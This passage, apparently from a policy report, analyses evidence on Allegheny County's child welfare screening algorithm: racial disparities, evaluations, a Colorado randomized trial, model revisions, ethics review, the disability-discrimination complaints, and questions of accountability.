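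For removals, the researchers could use CPS referrals as a comparison, subtracting any change in the CPS gap from the change in the GPS gap. By this measure, the gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The result is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. The county's 2023 summary gives 73 percent for the same outcome, a figure from the earlier version.

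The summary also says that, in the second Stanford evaluation, the gap had shrunk by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for case openings and 100 percent for removals. The county marked only the result for case openings as statistically significant. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services left this distinction out of its 2024 research summary.

The 100 percent figure needs particular care. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell from 8.7 to 5.0 percent for Black children and from 7.3 to 5.9 percent for white children. The gap was statistically significant before and not afterwards, but the change itself may not have been significant, because a small gap can lose its significance through chance or a smaller sample.

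For case openings, the county lists 91 percent from Rittenhouse and colleagues beside Stanford's 92. The 91 percent doesn't confirm Stanford's figure, because Stanford measured case openings among investigated children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues reported them in 2023 for referrals. The abstract of their paper's 2026 version no longer mentions case openings.

### Was the gap already closing?

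This comparison works only if the Black and white rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues judged from earlier years that they had been moving in parallel. The first Stanford evaluation suggests they were not in the 19 months before the launch, when the rate for Black children was falling by 0.67 points a month and the rate for white children by 0.22.

Calculated from the evaluation's fitted lines, the gap was about 13 points in January 2015, 5 points just before the launch and 7 points afterwards. On that reading, the gap narrowed before the tool arrived and then stopped narrowing. The evaluators noted that the halt in the decline was most noticeable for Black children. The lines are based on only 19 months of noisy data, so each of these figures could be several points out. Still, the answer depends a lot on whether we compare averages or trends.

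The yearly figures in Rittenhouse and colleagues can't show whether the tool changed which families were investigated. The gap dropped sharply in 2016, but the county launched the tool that August, so the 2016 figure includes seven months before the launch. The quarterly figures suggest a change around the launch, but they are noisy. The overall gap also grew again in later years.

The evidence is better for high-scoring families. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the gap narrowed by 6 points, or 65 percent, and stayed narrower. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default to investigate, which leaves less room for personal bias. Any other explanation has to account for why the change was greatest at these scores.

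The default can't explain all of it, though, because the scoring fault hid the "mandatory" label on most of the referrals that should have shown it in the data De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. The fault lasted about 30 of the 38 months after the launch.

### Why the tool alone gives a different answer

Cheng and colleagues simulated full compliance with the tool and found that the tool alone had a wider racial gap than staff using it. An article published by the Pulitzer Center quoted Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers, as saying, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." Meanwhile, the county cited evidence that the tool had narrowed racial gaps.

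The simulation compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, while the before-and-after studies compare staff using the tool with staff alone. The tool can produce the widest gap between Black and white families by itself and still narrow the gap when staff use it. As an invented example, suppose 50 of every 100 Black families and 30 of every 100 white families have high scores.

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
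|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone investigates every high-scoring family | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Staff alone investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families, 60% of high-scoring white families and 30% of the rest | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| Staff with the tool investigate 70% of all high-scoring families and 30% of the rest | 50 | 42 | 8 |

If the tool decided alone, the gap between Black and white families would come from the difference in their scores. Staff also treat high-scoring Black and white families differently, but their gap is smaller because they don't follow the scores closely. If the tool led staff to treat those families alike and changed nothing else, the gap would shrink. Stapleton's remark goes further than the simulation supports, because a comparison with the tool alone can't show whether the tool helped or harmed Black families. His team's later figures give him some support, since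 they show almost the same gap before and after the launch.

In the example, the gap shrinks only because staff investigate three more white families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes much child welfare intervention, made a similar complaint about the first evaluation. Allegheny County's press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), had announced a reduction in racial disparities, but NCCPR pointed out that for case openings, this meant opening more cases on white families.

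That is consistent with the evaluation, in which accurate investigations rose only for white children. NCCPR went too far in describing the parents as newly labeled child abusers, because a GPS case can't put anyone on the state registry. But it was right that a smaller gap doesn't show anyone is better off. Opening cases on the extra white families was an improvement if they needed help. If they didn't, the county narrowed the gap by intruding on more people. The evaluators accepted that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap in investigations could even mean a wider gap in how well children are protected.

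In both the first evaluation and the long study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed mostly because the unadjusted rate fell for Black children, while the rate for white children hardly changed.

### What else changed?

The first Stanford evaluation describes two other changes to screening that coincided with the tool's launch: new field-screen rules and a larger role for screeners in the decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, there were no other changes at that time. A before-and-after comparison measures the effects of the two changes together with those of the score and the mandatory label.

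The evaluators left out August to November 2016 because early limits on which referrals got a score meant that families with and without scores were not comparable.

The second evaluation had a harder task because much had changed between its two periods, which were more than three years apart. By the later period, staff had long experience of the tool, and the county had replaced the model and introduced the low-risk protocol. According to the evaluation's summary, the later period ran to March 2021, but according to its methods section, the referrals ended in October 2020 and the remaining months were for follow-up. Either way, most of the period fell after mid-March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools and changed home life.

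CPS referrals help to rule out changes that affected every investigation, but not changes specific to GPS referrals, such as fewer teachers seeing children who came to school hungry. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn against simply subtracting the CPS change from the GPS change, because the tool might have indirectly affected later decisions in both groups.

They argue that the combined effect may matter most, since a county is unlikely to introduce such a tool without new policies. Knowing the combined effect helps an official decide whether to keep the whole system, but it is less useful for deciding whether to drop the high-risk default and keep the score, or whether to restore the old field-screen rule for children aged four to six.

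### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* isolates the effect of the score. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a Colorado county randomly assigned households to have a score available to workers or not. Vaithianathan's team built the tool, which predicted removal on the same 1-to-20 scale. Teams of about five workers heard the allegation, looked at the score if they had one, and decided together whether to investigate. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the discussions where it was available.

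The score did not change how many families the teams investigated. With or without it, they were about as likely to investigate a child with a low score as one with a high score. Many high-scoring families already had open cases or recent investigations, and the current allegation often mattered more than the family's history.

Teams with the score still seem to have chosen different families to investigate than teams without it. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they investigated when the team had the score and 6 percent when it didn't. Children whose referrals the teams closed later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment if the team had the score, though this difference was only marginally significant.

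Across all the children, hospital admissions for injuries fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, a drop that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The result for an index of six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, met that standard (p = 0.046).

A possible explanation comes from the discussion notes, in which teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The researchers suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant in light of it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

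This is almost certainly the Larimer County trial, which Allegheny County cites as "Mills et al." *Better Together?* doesn't name the county, but Christopher Mills is one of its two authors and it reports the same kinds of outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists the trial's 56 percent reduction in racial gaps in hospital visits as statistically significant. According to the February 2026 version of *Better Together?*, an error in the statistical software's output made the reductions in gaps between groups look highly significant in earlier drafts, and these reductions are no longer distinguishable from zero.

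Without the score, teams in the trial were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and the gap almost disappeared when they had the score. However, some of the groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. The trial included only 170 Black children, under 4 percent of the sample, whereas about half of all referrals in Allegheny County involve a Black child.

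Unlike staff in Allegheny County, the Colorado workers also decided in teams, saw a score for each child and used a model without jail records. They investigated only about 30 percent of referrals. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann cautions that studies of a single place may not apply elsewhere, citing an early version of the Rittenhouse study as one example. A second trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in a different agency, found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small and too disrupted by the pandemic to show whether children were safer.

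The Colorado tool had no high-risk default, which is the difference that matters most for Allegheny County. Children in Colorado seem to have benefited from a score that staff were free to ignore. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if teams had been required to investigate high-scoring children, and concluded that the teams' own decisions were probably better. Allegheny County has not run the equivalent test, in which staff would see the same scores with and without the default.

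## Who could revise the tool, and what made them do it?

The leaders of the county's human services department would decide whether to run that test, drop the default or change the model. Allegheny County DHS wrote in 2024 that leadership had driven the policy changes around the tool, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. The same leaders had started the project. WITF (2021), a public radio station, traced the tool to Erin Dalton and her predecessor as head of the department, Marc Cherna, and called Dalton the tool's "biggest cheerleader". Vaithianathan's team supplied the first two models, and the county chose whether to adopt them.

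### Four sets of weights

| Version | In use | Who made it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Vaithianathan's team, for the county | The county's 2014 call for proposals |
| Version 2 | From December 2018 | Vaithianathan's team, for the county | Changes in the county's data and doubts about the re-referral score; the county also credits the Stanford evaluation |
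| "Version 2.1" (the ACLU's name) | Early 2021, and still in July 2021 | Not public | An update to Version 2, for reasons not made public |
| Version 3 | From some point between July 2021 and 2023 | Not public | Not public; possibly the plan to bring back behavioral health data |

Version 3 launched between July 2021 and the publication of the auditors' 2023 paper, which describes it as the current model. The ACLU received live scores from early 2021 and the weights in use that July, and both came from the earlier model. A chart in the county's 2024 research summary does label scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as Version 3, but it is based on the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used the latest model to score old referrals. The label almost certainly refers to that later scoring, and screeners in 2019 would have seen scores from Version 2.

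Outsiders know much less about Version 3 than about earlier versions. Version 3 predicts only removal and uses behavioral health diagnoses, which Version 2 had dropped. The county gave the ACLU Version 3's weights and some design information but not its training data, so the auditors ran most of their tests on Version 2.1. In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's public page did not mention Version 3 or any later change, and the newest methodology report it listed was from May 2019.

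That page describes staff using the score to decide whether to investigate, provide services or referrals, or offer "other less intrusive supports", whereas earlier documents describe a choice between investigating and closing the referral. The county may have widened the tool's use or just rewritten the page.

Version numbers also don't reflect some revisions that mattered a lot to particular families. In December 2016 the county made more referrals eligible for a score, and the scoring fault seems to have ended in early 2019. The ACLU notes that the protocols changed several times while Versions 2 and 2.1 were in use, so a family could get a different default from one year to the next even if the model stayed the same.

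### Did the evaluations lead to Version 2?

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) attributes Version 2 to the findings of the independent impact evaluation and to "continuous improvement". The dates suggest that the evaluation had little influence. The Stanford researchers studied referrals up to May 2018, Version 2 went live that December, and the county published the evaluation the following April. The researchers could have shared early results, but the developers would have been building the new model by then.

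To explain why they revised the model, its developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, cite changes in the county's data and the weaknesses of the re-referral score rather than the evaluation. The evaluation may have influenced the rules around the model more than the model itself.

For the other commissioned evaluation, Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed screeners in early 2017, while the scoring fault was active, and most said they had seen scores that looked wrong. The survey couldn't have revealed the fault by itself, because screeners would have disagreed with some correct scores too, but it was a good reason to compare a sample of scores with the records. The county published the survey in January 2018, and according to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted another 13 months.

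### What the ethics reviewers asked for

*Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) discusses the tool in the future tense and draws on two papers that the developers had finished in early 2016. The reviewers could influence the launch, but the county did not publish their review until April 2017, eight months after the launch, so the public could not use it to argue for or against launching the tool.

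They based their approval on a comparison with staff working without the tool. Every screening method makes mistakes, they argued, so the ethical question is whether the tool's mistakes are worse. They also thought it mattered that the tool would score families only after someone had called about them. An earlier option had been to score every child at birth, when nobody would have had a particular reason to look into the family.

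Dare and Gambrill took the racial disparities in the data seriously and discussed a well-known objection from policing. If police stop young Black men more often because of bias, a model fitted to those stops will recommend stopping more of them, and the new stops will seem to confirm the model. Dare and Gambrill accepted that the Allegheny tool might overstate the risk to a family with a long child welfare history, but argued that the consequence was different because a high score leads to a visit by someone whose job is to find out the real risk and to help.

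That argument holds only if the visit is both accurate and helpful, so the reviewers attached conditions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the county's reply alongside their review.

| What the reviewers wanted | The county's response |
|---|---|
| Training about the tool's errors and confirmation bias | Three hours of training before the launch, including group discussion of realistic referrals |
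| Access only for trained staff who need the score | Agreed |
| Continuing checks on the tool, the training and the services | Two outside evaluations, automated weekly reports, and a plan to revisit the model within a year |
| Rules for using the records of people at the edge of a referral | Not considered a relevant concern, because the county owned the data and screeners could already see it |
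| Effective, supportive help for families with high scores | Agreed in principle, but the county defined the "intervention" as the investigation itself |
| Enough money and staff to provide that help | No specific answer |

The review's clearest effect was on the training, since the county says the reviewers' suggestions informed its content. The promised checks worked less well. Wrong scores kept reaching screeners despite the weekly reports, and the county later admitted that in late 2017 nobody was monitoring how long referrals waited for a score. The developers revisited the model within a year and tried the random forest, but the county kept the original for 28 months.

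The disagreement about the word "intervention" matters because Dare and Gambrill could tolerate some inflated scores only in the expectation that families would get something useful out of the visit. If a high score leads to an investigation, and help comes only if the investigator opens a case, a family with an inflated score may go through an intrusive investigation and get no help. The reviewers themselves asked why anyone should pursue better prediction if the services offered afterwards don't work.

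The old rule required a field screen for children under seven. The developers found that staff were more inclined to screen out Black children under that age and more inclined to screen in older Black children. Dare and Gambrill took this as a sign that the extra information from field screens reduced racial disparities. Oddly, the county repeated the finding in its reply right after announcing that it had lowered the age for mandatory field screens, which meant requiring them for fewer children.

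It had also encouraged screeners to order more field screens at their own discretion. But the finding was about visits that staff had to make, and if it supported any policy, it supported keeping the old one. (It is weak evidence either way, because calls about toddlers and calls about teenagers differ in many respects besides the rule.)

### Parents, community groups and screeners

The county lists community feedback among the steps it took before the launch. In its records, the decision most clearly linked to that feedback is the one to leave race out of the model. The county treated that decision as a policy question and laid out the alternatives in numbers. It seems not to have done this for the juvenile probation records or the rule that the highest-scoring child determines the household's score.

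Some residents wanted more openness and oversight. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports, one Pennsylvania county turns to algorithms for triaging safety* quoted a request in 2019 for the county to make the model's weights public. MuckRock also interviewed Beth Schwanke, who ran the University of Pittsburgh's institute for cyber law and policy. She praised much of the county's work but thought the lack of oversight of automated decisions in local government was "frankly scary", so she was helping to form a community task force on them.

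The fullest record of what families think comes from discussion groups with 35 participants, which Logan Stapleton and colleagues described in 2022. Participants were mostly negative about such models, which they thought widened surveillance and made the agency more punitive. They wanted the money to go to families, and they wanted affected families to have more say in how the county used these tools. According to the ACLU, they also proposed measures unrelated to software, such as better hiring and training of caseworkers and changes to state law.

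The county cited the narrower racial gaps and replied that the researchers had not shown participants this evidence, and that some complaints were about the child welfare system as a whole. Those are reasonable replies to the claim that the tool makes racial bias worse, but they don't answer the requests about money and participation, because a study of screening rates can't show whether parents should have a say. No public evidence shows that the groups changed a variable, a threshold or a protocol.

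Screeners had more effect than any outside group, since their doubts helped to end the re-referral model and bring the allegations into the score. Yet some of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in 2021 felt that the county discounted their feedback. These accounts are compatible, because staff knew so little about the model that they would have had trouble telling whether a complaint had changed anything. The developers needed the screeners' cooperation, since a score that screeners ignore is useless, but they could finish a model without any parent's agreement.

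### The Associated Press and the Justice Department

In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the tool's racial disparities and of how little families knew about it. The AP said it had spent more than a year cultivating the sources who gave its reporters research on the tool's impact. The county posted a reply in May.

A second investigation concerned disability. Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, along with records of a federal disability benefit. They also reported that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had taken an interest. Two people told the reporters that these lawyers had urged them to file formal complaints, citing the AP's work, and several complaints were filed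 that autumn.

The county said in January 2023 that it had not heard from the department. It defended the disability data as predictive and said it was not aware of concerns about these variables from past research or community feedback. Eight days before the article appeared, the ACLU had asked the county to comment on a paper that raised such concerns, although the county may have written its statement before that request. The county also said that it had sometimes removed such data from the model. It did so for Version 2, but not because of concern about discrimination.

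In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the law professor Robyn Powell argues that using such records breaks the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the act bars public bodies from using screening tools or criteria that single out people with disabilities. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's two lead developers, replies that she knows of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or on a computer, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use.

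Her reply shows that the practice is common but doesn't show that it is lawful. The county argues that the data are predictive, but the ACLU found that Version 2.1 was almost as accurate without them, which weakens that argument. However, that version had only three behavioral health variables. The fuller diagnoses in Version 3 might improve accuracy more, or penalize the families concerned more heavily, but nobody has published a test.

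The best-known complaint came from Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a couple with intellectual disabilities. Doctors admitted their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in October 2021 with dehydration and malnutrition. A caller then told the state hotline that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed feeding, according to *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024). The county took the baby into custody about a week later.

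Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If the caseworker did say this, someone had broken the county's rule that nobody who handles a case after the hotline may learn the score. But the county would very probably have investigated whatever the score was, because the report said that the parents of a hospitalized baby weren't feeding her enough. The case is a more direct test of how caseworkers and courts treat disabled parents than of the tool.

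The couple sued the county, caseworkers and supervisors over that treatment in February 2024, alleging that the agency had set out to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. WPXI (2026) reported that a federal judge has since refused to dismiss the case, which lets it go ahead but doesn't decide who is right. Neither news report of the suit mentions the screening tool.

Frank says the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023, and the Associated Press also says its reporting launched one. The department declined to comment to either publication, and no finding, settlement or closure appears to have become public since. The investigation may have lapsed. In July 2025 the Office of Senator Welch (2025) published a memo reporting that the Civil Rights Division had dropped investigations, cases and settlements after new guidance instructing its lawyers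 to put the president's executive orders first. Nothing public shows whether the Allegheny investigation was among them. The county was still using the tool in October 2026, and no change to the tool is known to be connected to the federal scrutiny.

### Why Oregon stopped

In 2018, Oregon began using a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny County's. It dropped the tool in 2022 because of concerns about racial equity, after the AP's first investigation, which was mainly about Allegheny County. Allegheny County kept its own tool.

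The difference is probably partly due to who was in charge. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* describes an Oregon agency that was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years and had been under a crisis oversight board ordered by the governor. A new director there could drop the tool without rejecting her own project. In Allegheny County, the people who would have had to decide to drop it had championed it from the start and had several evaluations to cite in its defense.

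Oregon's decision to drop its tool in 2022 doesn't show that Allegheny County should have done the same. Oregon's staff still had to decide which calls to investigate, and any inconsistency or bias they had before they used the tool could return. To learn whether families were better off, researchers would have to compare the staff's screening decisions before and after the change.

### Were the design choices really policy?

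The ACLU's auditors, who worked with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, discuss the county's revisions to the tool as part of a wider argument that when a government agency buys a model, it in practice hands the developers some of its power to make policy. They build on work by the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger. An agency that writes a rule usually has to give reasons, and courts can strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary and capricious". A model's developers make many choices with similar effects, but nobody has to justify those choices in the same way.

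The argument is most convincing about models that are almost equally accurate, like those with and without the juvenile probation records. Choosing between them requires a consideration other than accuracy, such as whether a teenager's old offense should count against a family, and a statistician has no special authority on that. The cut-off of 18 is an even clearer case, because data can't determine how many investigations are worth one prevented injury.

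The auditors also object that families have no way to contest a score. Parents don't see it and often don't know that the tool exists. An ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that she knew of no agency that gave investigated parents their score. Larimer County, Colorado, had planned to, and a manager there, quoted by WHYY, called it "unethical not to share the score with families".

In partial defense of the tool, the county can fairly point out that before 2016 each screener made similar choices on every call, and nobody wrote them down. Dare and Gambrill argued that a model is more transparent than that. The ACLU's audit supports them, because the ACLU could refit the model without probation records and count the families affected, which is impossible with a screener's judgment.

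The county also made such work possible by being unusually open, and much of the evidence against the tool comes from records that the county handed over. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) collected the methodology, the ethical review and both commissioned evaluations. The department also shared weights and data with the ACLU and helped Cheng and colleagues correct their results.

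Publishing a methodology after launch lets people criticize the county's decisions but doesn't give them a part in making them. The county launched Version 1 in August 2016 and published the methodology and ethical review in 2017. It launched Version 2 in December 2018 and published the methodology in April 2019. It lists no methodology for Version 3 on its public page, and it had not answered the ACLU's requests for comment when the audit came out.

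Department leaders answer to an elected county executive, so someone accountable was involved. But a voter who wanted to keep the low-risk rule at a score of 10, or who objected to the return of psychiatric diagnoses, could have learned of the change only after it took effect. The county could publish each proposed version before launching it, along with the number of families whose default would change and the effect of leaving out the disputed records. The developers had already produced a similar table for race in Version 1.
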